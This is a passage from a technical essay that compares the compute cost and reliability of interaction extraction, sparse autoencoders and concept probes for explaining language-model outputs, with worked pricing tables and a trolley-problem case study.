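Now suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens and the analyst divides it into 100 segments of 1,000 tokens. With 100 variables instead of 1,000, ProxySPEX needs only about 1,300 to 5,300 calls, but each call is much longer, averaging about 50,000 tokens if a short placeholder replaces each masked segment.

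| Method | Calls | Input tokens | At $2 per million | At $4 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX, smallest budget | 1,300 | 66 million | $130 | $270 | $660 |
| ProxySPEX, largest budget | 5,300 | 266 million | $530 | $1,060 | $2,700 |
| SPEX with 256 bins | 31,488 | 1.6 billion | $3,100 | $6,300 | $15,700 |

Placeholders as long as the original segments would double these prices.

Prompt caching can save at most about 11% in an extraction with 5,300 masks, even though all the calls contain parts of the same text. A model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price or less for tokens whose results a later request can reuse. But each token's results depend on all the tokens before it, so reuse stops at the first difference between two prompts. Two random masks agree on only one segment on average before they differ.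 Even if the analyst sorts the masks so that similar beginnings follow each other, a new mask will share only about its first 12 segments with the closest earlier one, which is why the possible saving is so small.

Caching can even make the extraction more expensive. It is on by default, and for GPT-5.6 and later models OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price for input written to the cache. With random masks, the analyst would pay this surcharge on nearly every call and rarely benefit. The analyst can avoid the surcharge by switching to explicit caching and not marking any text for storage. The surcharge doesn't affect the 1,000-token prompts in the earlier calculation because they are below the 1,024-token minimum for caching.

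Caching lowers the cost when the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If the first 90 segments are a fixed background and the last ten are variables, an exact extraction takes 1,024 calls. On GPT-6 Sol, this costs about $29 if every call after the first reuses the background, compared with $195 without caching. Caching also makes repeated runs of one long masked prompt cheaper. At the usual cached price, the input for 100 runs costs about as much as the input for 11 uncached runs.

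### The trolley problem on GPT-4o mini

Kang and colleagues tested a closed model, the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, on their altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is already heading away from the five people. The reader stands near a lever that would change the trolley's direction, and pulling it may cause physical strain because the reader hasn't stretched. The model had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The right answer is "true", but the model nearly always answered "false".

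In the system instruction, the researchers told the model to reply with one word. For each masked version of the story, they subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". This works through an ordinary interface because it requires the log-probabilities of only two tokens. They masked words in the story but not in the question, so "pull the lever" always appeared at the end.

SHAP, which scores words individually, rated the two occurrences of "trolley" as the strongest influences towards the wrong answer, while the last sentence of the story seemed to help. SPEX found a four-word interaction between those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". For a text as long as the story, about 47 words, SPEX would make up to 27,648 calls with the default settings for the paper's experiments. This would cost less than a dollar at GPT-4o mini's current price.

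In April 2026, Butler and colleagues described a test of this explanation on rewritten text. Replacing only "trolley", SHAP's top-ranked word, with synonyms such as "tram" or "streetcar" barely changed the model's answers. Replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate from about 92% to near zero. This is much stronger evidence than the interaction alone. The rewritten story is ordinary text, so the improvement can't be a reaction to blanks, and the comparison shows that "trolley" didn't explain the failure by itself.

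The result doesn't prove that the four words have to work together. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have been enough, in which case "trolley" would be irrelevant. Butler and colleagues also don't say how many synonyms they tried or whether they changed "lever" in the question too. If they didn't, the question referred to a "lever" that the story called something else. To settle whether the four words have to work together, the analyst could run the model on 16 versions of the story, one for each combination of original words and synonyms. This would be an exact extraction with four variables, using synonyms as the baseline.

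GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and it answered without a separate reasoning stage. The case shows that SPEX can find a useful hypothesis through a commercial interface, but it provides no evidence that GPT-6 Astra has similar interactions or that an analyst could find them.

### Long answers, reasoning and tools

Lou and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a single target token may not capture multi-step reasoning or long answers. Kang and colleagues' score for a long answer averages over all its tokens, which can hide the part that matters. Suppose a model writes a 200-token legal opinion and the conclusion depends on the word "not". If masking a clause lowers the log-probability of "not" by 4 and changes nothing else, the average falls by only 0.02. Small changes in the probabilities of the other words could easily hide this drop.

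With an open-weight model, the analyst can score a single token such as "not" separately without further model calls, because scoring the whole answer already gives the probability of every token in it. Each token or sentence can then have its own list of interactions. But each score is conditional on the earlier part of the answer, so after "The defendant is", the next word may depend as much on that phrase as on the prompt.

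The model can also write a new answer to each masked prompt, which is then compared with the original answer, for example using text embeddings. This works on closed models too, but the result also depends on the similarity measure, which may score "guilty" and "not guilty" as nearly the same. Generating 300 output tokens per call would also raise the cost of 80,000 calls on GPT-6 Sol from $160 to $400.

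Hidden reasoning changes what a token probability means. The probability of an answer a, given a prompt x, is

p(a | x) = Σ over c of p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

where c runs over all the reasoning texts the model might write. Suppose a model reasons its way to "true" in 60% of runs and to "false" in 40%, and afterwards gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. A single run would suggest that the model is almost certain, although it changes its mind from run to run. Even if OpenAI returned the probability of the final token, an analyst would need many complete runs to measure how the prompt affects the answer.

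Extraction takes much less compute with reasoning turned off, but it then explains how the model answers without reasoning. A model that solves an arithmetic problem in several written steps may guess when it has to answer immediately, and the interactions behind the guess may have little to do with those steps. The analyst should at least compare the answers to the full prompt in both modes. If they differ, the extraction can't explain the answer that users get with reasoning on, and even if they agree, the model may have reached them for different reasons.

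When a model uses tools, its earlier actions can change the text it reads later. If masking a word changes a search query, the search returns different documents, which may change the final answer. The analyst can reuse the original search results for every masked prompt, which isolates the last step but ignores the word's influence on the search. Or the model can search again each time, so that the measured effect includes changes in the search results. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search per call adds $200 to $800 to an extraction with 20,000 to 80,000 calls. An agent that sends emails or changes files would need a simulated environment, because otherwise it could repeat those actions on every call.

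### From one prompt to a thousand

All of these prices buy an explanation of one prompt. To learn what a model does in general, an analyst might repeat the extraction on 1,000 prompts of 1,000 words:

| Input price per million tokens | 1,000 prompts, 20,000 calls each | 1,000 prompts, 80,000 calls each |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| $2 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| $4 | $80,000 | $320,000 |
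| $10 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

A large company could afford this, but the 80 million calls would take almost four days at OpenAI's highest standard limit for Astra, which is 15,000 requests a minute. At the lowest tier's limit of a million tokens a minute, they would take nearly two months.

Interpreting the results may be harder than paying for them. If each extraction returns 80 interactions, 1,000 extractions will give the analyst 80,000 sets of words, most of which occur in only one prompt. Kang and colleagues warn that reading interactions by hand can be slow even for individual explanations. Combining interactions across prompts usually requires a way to decide whether "trolley" in one prompt plays the same role as "train" in another.

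Using extraction to find a hypothesis and then testing it directly is much cheaper. An analyst might suspect from the trolley case that models fail on altered puzzles because certain words recall the famous version. Testing four such words in each of 1,000 altered puzzles takes 16 versions per puzzle, or 16,000 calls. At 100 tokens per call, this costs about $3 on GPT-6 Sol. With 1,000-token prompts it would cost $32, which is still less than a single extraction at the smallest budget. The test would show how common this kind of failure is, but it could miss failures whose causes the analyst didn't think to test.

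## What sparse autoencoders and probes deliver for their cost

An analyst can train a sparse autoencoder or concept probe once on a model's activations, then apply it to any prompt with little more compute than running the model takes. An interaction extraction has to be repeated for every prompt. Training an autoencoder or probe requires access to the activations, however, so outsiders can't use these methods on a closed model.

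### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token, a layer of a language model produces a vector x, a list of a few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary that has far more entries than x has numbers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper on autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, describe two steps:

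f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

In the first line, the encoder computes one number for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. In the second, the decoder multiplies each remaining number by its entry's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Researchers call the entries latents to distinguish them from the features the model itself may use.

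Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero latents)

so each active latent has to reduce the error by more than λ to be worth its place. Autoencoders differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early ones penalised the sum of the latents' values instead of their number, and TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest values. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. They also replace the simple count in the formula with a penalty for straying from a target, such as 10 or 100 active latents.

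In an invented example, a model's activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, all biases are zero, and every threshold is 2.5. For x = (1.8, 2.4), the encoder computes 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the last value passes its threshold, and the decoder returns 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), an exact match. For x = (1.9, 2.3), the values are 1.9, 2.3 and 2.98, so the decoder returns about (1.79, 2.38), with a squared error of 0.02. Using the other two latents instead would remove this error, but training favors the single latent unless λ is below 0.02.

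Training a sparse autoencoder uses no labels, so the analyst has to find out afterwards what a latent stands for. Usually a language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. To test the description, a model that is given only that description has to pick out other passages that activate the latent.

### How a concept probe works

With a probe, the analyst chooses the concept first. They collect texts with and without it, run the model on each, and fit a classifier to the activations, usually by logistic regression:

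p(concept | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The vector w has one weight for each number in x, about 3,600 for Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on up to 1,024 examples per concept. They used the activations at the last token because by then the model has read the whole text. An exact extraction from one prompt with ten variables also takes 1,024 model calls.

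A good probe shows that an analyst can read the concept from the activations, but not that the model uses it for its answer. To test that, the analyst has to change the activations, for example by removing the part along w, and see whether the answer changes.

### What each method costs

The simplest common measure is the amount of text that has to pass through the model.

| Task | Tokens through the model |
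|---|---|
| One probe, 1,024 examples of 100 tokens | 0.1 million |
| One interaction extraction from 1,000 words | 20 to 80 million |
| One autoencoder in the SAEBench study | 500 million |
| One autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope release | 4 to 16 billion |

Each autoencoder in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) covers a single layer. Training one takes as many tokens as extracting interactions from 6 to 25 long prompts, plus the computation needed to update the autoencoder's weights. An autoencoder may therefore take less compute if an analyst needs only one layer and wants to study more than a few dozen prompts.

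Covering every layer takes much more compute. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that the first Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders, used about 15% of the compute needed to train Gemma 2 9B, and had to save about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, 15% of its training comes to about 6.5 × 10^22 operations. One extraction of 20,000 calls from a 1,000-token prompt takes about 3.6 × 10^17 operations on the same model. The collection therefore used as much compute as about 180,000 extractions at this budget, the smallest, or 45,000 at the largest.

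Gemma Scope 2 covers models with up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders at three places in every layer, in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity. They also trained transcoders, which approximate part of a layer's computation instead of its output. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, so it has 744 autoencoders, not counting the transcoders or the extra versions for selected layers. An autoencoder that reads a vector of 5,376 numbers with 262,144 latents has about 2.8 billion weights, a tenth as many as the model. The 744 autoencoders together have about a trillion weights.

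Once someone has published the weights, others can use them with little extra computation. Encoding one layer of that model with the larger dictionary adds about 5% to the computation for each token. A new model needs a new dictionary, or at least further training of an existing one. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the base models' autoencoders and trained them further on conversations. They say that a high-quality collection of autoencoders takes a lot of resources compared with probing. Developers who release a new frontier model every few months would have to repeat this work each time.

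Getting labeled examples can be the most laborious part of training a probe. A thousand headlines with known dates take almost no work to label, but a thousand examples of a model deceiving its user may be hard to obtain. Each new concept also needs new labels, while an autoencoder with 65,000 latents provides 65,000 candidate concepts at once.

### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

To test how much of the model's behaviour a dictionary preserves, researchers replace the activations with the autoencoder's output and let the model continue. Karvonen and colleagues define the loss recovered as

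(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstructed activations, and H₀ its loss with those activations set to zero. Like R² on half-masked prompts, this score can be high although a lot is missing. If H is 2, H₀ is 12 and H* is 2.5, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss. Yet an increase of 0.5 means that the model's probability for the correct next token has dropped by about 40%, taking the geometric average over tokens.

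Even a perfect score would not make the latents meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct everything with one active latent at a time, yet we would learn nothing from it. Similarly, the 1,024 interaction effects can reproduce any 1,024 outputs, so an exact fit does not show that the effects are meaningful.

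SAEBench scored over 200 autoencoders of seven kinds on eight metrics, mostly using Gemma-2-2B. Ranking them by reconstruction often gave a different order from ranking them by the other metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to learn broad and narrow concepts together. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and made single latents easier to describe, but with most designs it also made concepts harder to isolate in a few latents.

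*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of these metrics by scoring the same autoencoder repeatedly, by following scores during training, and by using artificial activations whose true features are known. Two metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed several of these checks. The first starts with a classifier that confuses, for example, profession with gender, and measures how much it improves when the analyst switches off the latents most closely linked to gender. The second measures whether switching off the latents for one class damages only the probe for that class. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoder worse.

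The problem also occurs at less extreme settings. With 50 latents switched off, targeted probe perturbation scores averaged 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Karvonen and colleagues cited a 30% to 40% lead on spurious correlation removal and on a measure of missing concepts as clear evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders, but half of that evidence now looks doubtful.

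The most reliable metric tested was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' probing test with 113 datasets, but even it had trouble separating similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and on many of the others a different variant scored best in each round of training. Developers who compare two designs with one training run each may therefore be choosing at random.

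### Features against plain probes

The most direct test of what a sparse autoencoder adds is to compare probes trained on its latents with probes trained on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma-2-9B, from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and replicated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B. They expected latents to help most when data are poor, because a classifier that starts from meaningful units has less to learn.

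To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagined an analyst who tries several ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new examples. They then added autoencoder probes to the choices. With plenty of balanced data, the analyst picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes also gave no advantage when the training set was reduced to as few as two examples, or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In a separate test with wrong labels, where validation data can't guide the choice, plain logistic regression did better on average than autoencoder probes.

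The autoencoder probes were also less robust to changes in the input. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. A check with 15 languages showed that the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that its response depended on the language.

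Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes when they took each latent's highest value over all tokens of a text, instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, their autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then built a better ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell by more than half, to 8.7%. The paper lists 60 datasets for this test, but the three percentages correspond to nine, one and four wins out of 46. With either total, the differences come from a handful of datasets.

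These results are consistent with the finding in SAEBench that probes on a few latents beat probes on a few raw numbers from the activation vector. Single latents are much better than single raw numbers at separating concepts. A full probe can combine all the numbers in x, so it doesn't have to rely on a few of them. An autoencoder adds no information to x and loses whatever it fails to reconstruct, so its advantage has to come from making the information easier to use.

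Kantamneni and colleagues concede that detection is only one use of a dictionary, and that even the model's true features might improve on plain probes only slightly. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) address part of this by generating artificial activations from known directions. Autoencoders did poorly at probing there too, although the data were built to suit them. One type of autoencoder also improved its reconstruction by exploiting overlap between features, without learning the true ones. The weakness therefore can't come only from language models storing concepts in a form that doesn't suit autoencoders.

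Analysts can also use autoencoders to try to change a model's behaviour. In this method, called steering, they add a latent's direction to the activations and check whether the output moves towards the concept. *AxBench* (2025) claims in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform autoencoders at this. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, using the same benchmark's ratings on two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it with topics from Stack Exchange forums. For one of these ratings, a language model scores how clearly the concept appears from 0 to 2, with instructions to ignore grammar and coherence. A model that merely repeats a word for the concept could therefore score well, so this rating has to be read together with a measure of text quality. Even when adding a direction pushes a model towards a concept, the model may not have been using that direction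 on the prompt an analyst wants to explain.

The RAVEL benchmark tests whether an analyst can change one fact in a model while preserving another, such as making the model treat Paris as a Japanese city while it still associates Paris with the French language. Chanin measured a score of 0.71 for a standard Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples. That method was trained for longer, which may explain part of the gap. The autoencoder also needed labels, because the test uses them to choose which latents to change.

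Sparse autoencoders have also had successes. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work in which latents helped to remove a bias from a classifier and to find unwanted features in a model that rates answers. Google DeepMind (2025) credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations and on identifying secret information stored in a model. In these tasks the analyst doesn't know in advance what to look for, so a benchmark with fixed labels is a poor measure of how well a method handles them. But the tasks are harder to score, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that the earlier studies each report success on a single example and vary in how carefully they tested alternatives.

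McDougall and colleagues at Google write that they are now "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and more interested in practical tasks such as debugging strange behaviour. That seems a sensible reading of the evidence, though the evidence comes mostly from small models. The autoencoders in the SAEBench study, the comparison with probes and Chanin's audit were all trained on models with at most 9 billion parameters.

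### Missing and divided concepts

The "living room" latent is narrower than its description. The penalty on active latents produces a more systematic mismatch called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "pig" and one for "mammal". Every pig is a mammal, so both should be active on a text about pigs, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the "pig" latent's direction also includes the direction for "mammal", the "mammal" latent can stay off, which lowers the penalty to λ without increasing the error. The "mammal" latent then represents only mammals other than pigs.

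A latent's exceptions can be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S which might respond to 95% of such words and miss the other 5% for no visible reason. An analyst who finds the latent inactive on a prompt therefore can't conclude that the model has ignored the first letter. A probe doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its training doesn't reward it for staying inactive on some examples of the concept.

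Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides a broad latent into several narrower ones. The list of concepts a model appears to use therefore depends on the dictionary's size, just as the list of interactions depends on which words the analyst treats as variables. The list of concepts may also depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. McDougall and colleagues released versions of some of their autoencoders trained with different random seeds, so others can check whether the same latents reappear. This check is like repeating an extraction with new masks, and an analyst should do it before treating an individual latent as a fact about the model.

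The latents may also fail to capture a large part of the activations. When Karvonen and colleagues switch latents off, they usually calculate the reconstruction error first and add it back, so that the change affects only the chosen latents. The model therefore still uses whatever information the error contains. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much autoencoders miss and how much this matters in practice.

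### Detecting a correlate

Probes learn whatever separates the examples, which may not be the concept in the label. In a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. It could tell them apart because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe trained on that dataset could appear to detect machine-written text but fail once someone trimmed the spaces.

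The latent helped reveal the problem because it came with examples of other text that activated it. But the same inspection works on an ordinary probe. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

They found something similar in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar conflicted with many of the labels, often on sentences that did look ungrammatical. They then had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The latent did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because it wasn't trained on the wrong labels. But among the sentences labelled grammatical, most of those that logistic regression flagged were also ungrammatical,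 so an analyst could have found the errors without a sparse autoencoder.

A latent's description can also mislead by omitting a concept that the latent detects well. One latent recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed this latent.

Interaction extraction is less prone to this kind of mistake because masking the full stop shows whether it affects the answer. However, the change in the answer may also be a reaction to the mask itself.

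### Autoencoders, probes and interactions side by side

Kang et al. and Butler et al. compare their extraction methods with other methods that mask the input, while Karvonen et al. and Kantamneni et al. compare autoencoders with other methods that read activations. Scores from the two kinds of study, such as R² and AUC, have no common scale, but the methods can still be compared by what they require and what an analyst can do with the results.

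| | Sparse autoencoder | Concept probe | Interaction extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | activations | activations | outputs only |
| Cost to set up | hundreds of millions of tokens or more per layer | about a thousand model calls per concept | none |
| Cost per prompt | one model call plus the encoder | one model call | 1,024 calls for ten words, about 20,000 to 80,000 for a thousand |
| Labels needed | none for training, some for choosing and checking latents | yes, for every concept | none |
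| Faithfulness test | the model's loss with reconstructed activations | accuracy on new examples, then a change to the activations | R² on new masks, then rewritten prompts |
| Reuse across prompts | yes, although latents can miss cases | yes, if the new prompts resemble the labelled ones | no |
| Unexpected findings | any concept in the dictionary | few, because the analyst chooses the concept | any combination of the chosen variables |

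A probe is the obvious choice for monitoring. A developer checking millions of conversations for one known risk can run one extra multiplication per token, but 20,000 model calls per conversation would take too much compute. An autoencoder suits searching many prompts for something the developer hasn't thought of. Extraction suits explaining a single puzzling answer, especially when the analyst can't see the model's activations. It also shows which words to change, which a latent doesn't do by itself.

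A direct comparison would need one open-weight model and one failure that an analyst could explain with each of the three methods. The altered trolley problem would be suitable if an open-weight model also gets it wrong. With extraction, the analyst would look for a few words that cause the mistake and replace them with synonyms. With an autoencoder, they would look for latents active on both the famous puzzle and the altered one, and switch them off. With a probe, they would label a few hundred puzzles as original or altered, find the direction that separates them, and change the activations along it. A fair comparison would measure how much each intervention reduces the error rate on new altered puzzles, for the same compute and without spoiling the answers to the original. Random words, latents and directions should serve as controls, because damaging the model at random can also change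 its answer.

### Interactions inside the model

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They chose three groups of three neighbouring layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model, and each extraction covered one group, which gave it 96 variables. To mask a head, they set its output to zero.

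The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. For each group of layers, Butler and colleagues measured this accuracy with 5,000 random selections of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor. The model had to answer 600,000 questions per group, but the result describes its behaviour on a whole task. Heads, unlike words, are the same in every prompt, so the results can also carry over to new prompts.

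They used the results to decide which heads to remove. On 111 questions held out from the extraction, the models pruned with ProxySPEX answered more accurately than those pruned with a linear fit or with the best of 5,000 random selections. In their April 2026 summary, Butler and colleagues add that pruning can improve the model's performance on this task. However, with 111 questions, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a small improvement could be due to chance.

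In the early layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. Interactions became more important in the later layers, and most were between heads in the same layer. The method may have produced some of these same-layer interactions. After removing heads from a layer, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining ones to compensate, doubling it if half were left. A head's contribution then depends on how many others in its layer are present, which creates an interaction even if the heads work independently. They used the same correction in all layers, so it doesn't readily explain why interactions grow with depth.

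Interactions among a dictionary's latents could connect words to mechanisms. McDougall and colleagues explain that the direct connections between transcoder latents in different layers are linear if the analyst holds the attention patterns fixed. Contributions to a later latent therefore add up before its threshold applies. Suppose a latent for "beginner" has a threshold of 1.5 and receives 1 from a latent for "green" and 1 from a latent for "hand". Either input alone leaves it at 0, but both together give it a value of 2. The pair therefore has an AND effect of 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. Such a threshold would be an internal cause of an interaction concept, and extraction alone can't identify that cause.

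An analyst could look for such effects by masking latents instead of words. In the sparsest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, about ten latents are active at a token, so an exact extraction at one token and one layer takes 1,024 calls. A 100-token prompt has about 1,000 active latents, so extracting over all of it takes about as many calls as masking words in a 1,000-word prompt. But the analyst could then compare results between prompts, since "trolley" in one and "tram" in another may activate the same latent.

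If the analyst adds the reconstruction error back to every masked version, it becomes part of the fixed background, like the unselected words in a long prompt. Each measured effect then includes the interactions between the chosen latents and everything the dictionary failed to capture. Leaving the error out avoids this, but the extracted interactions then describe a degraded version of the model.
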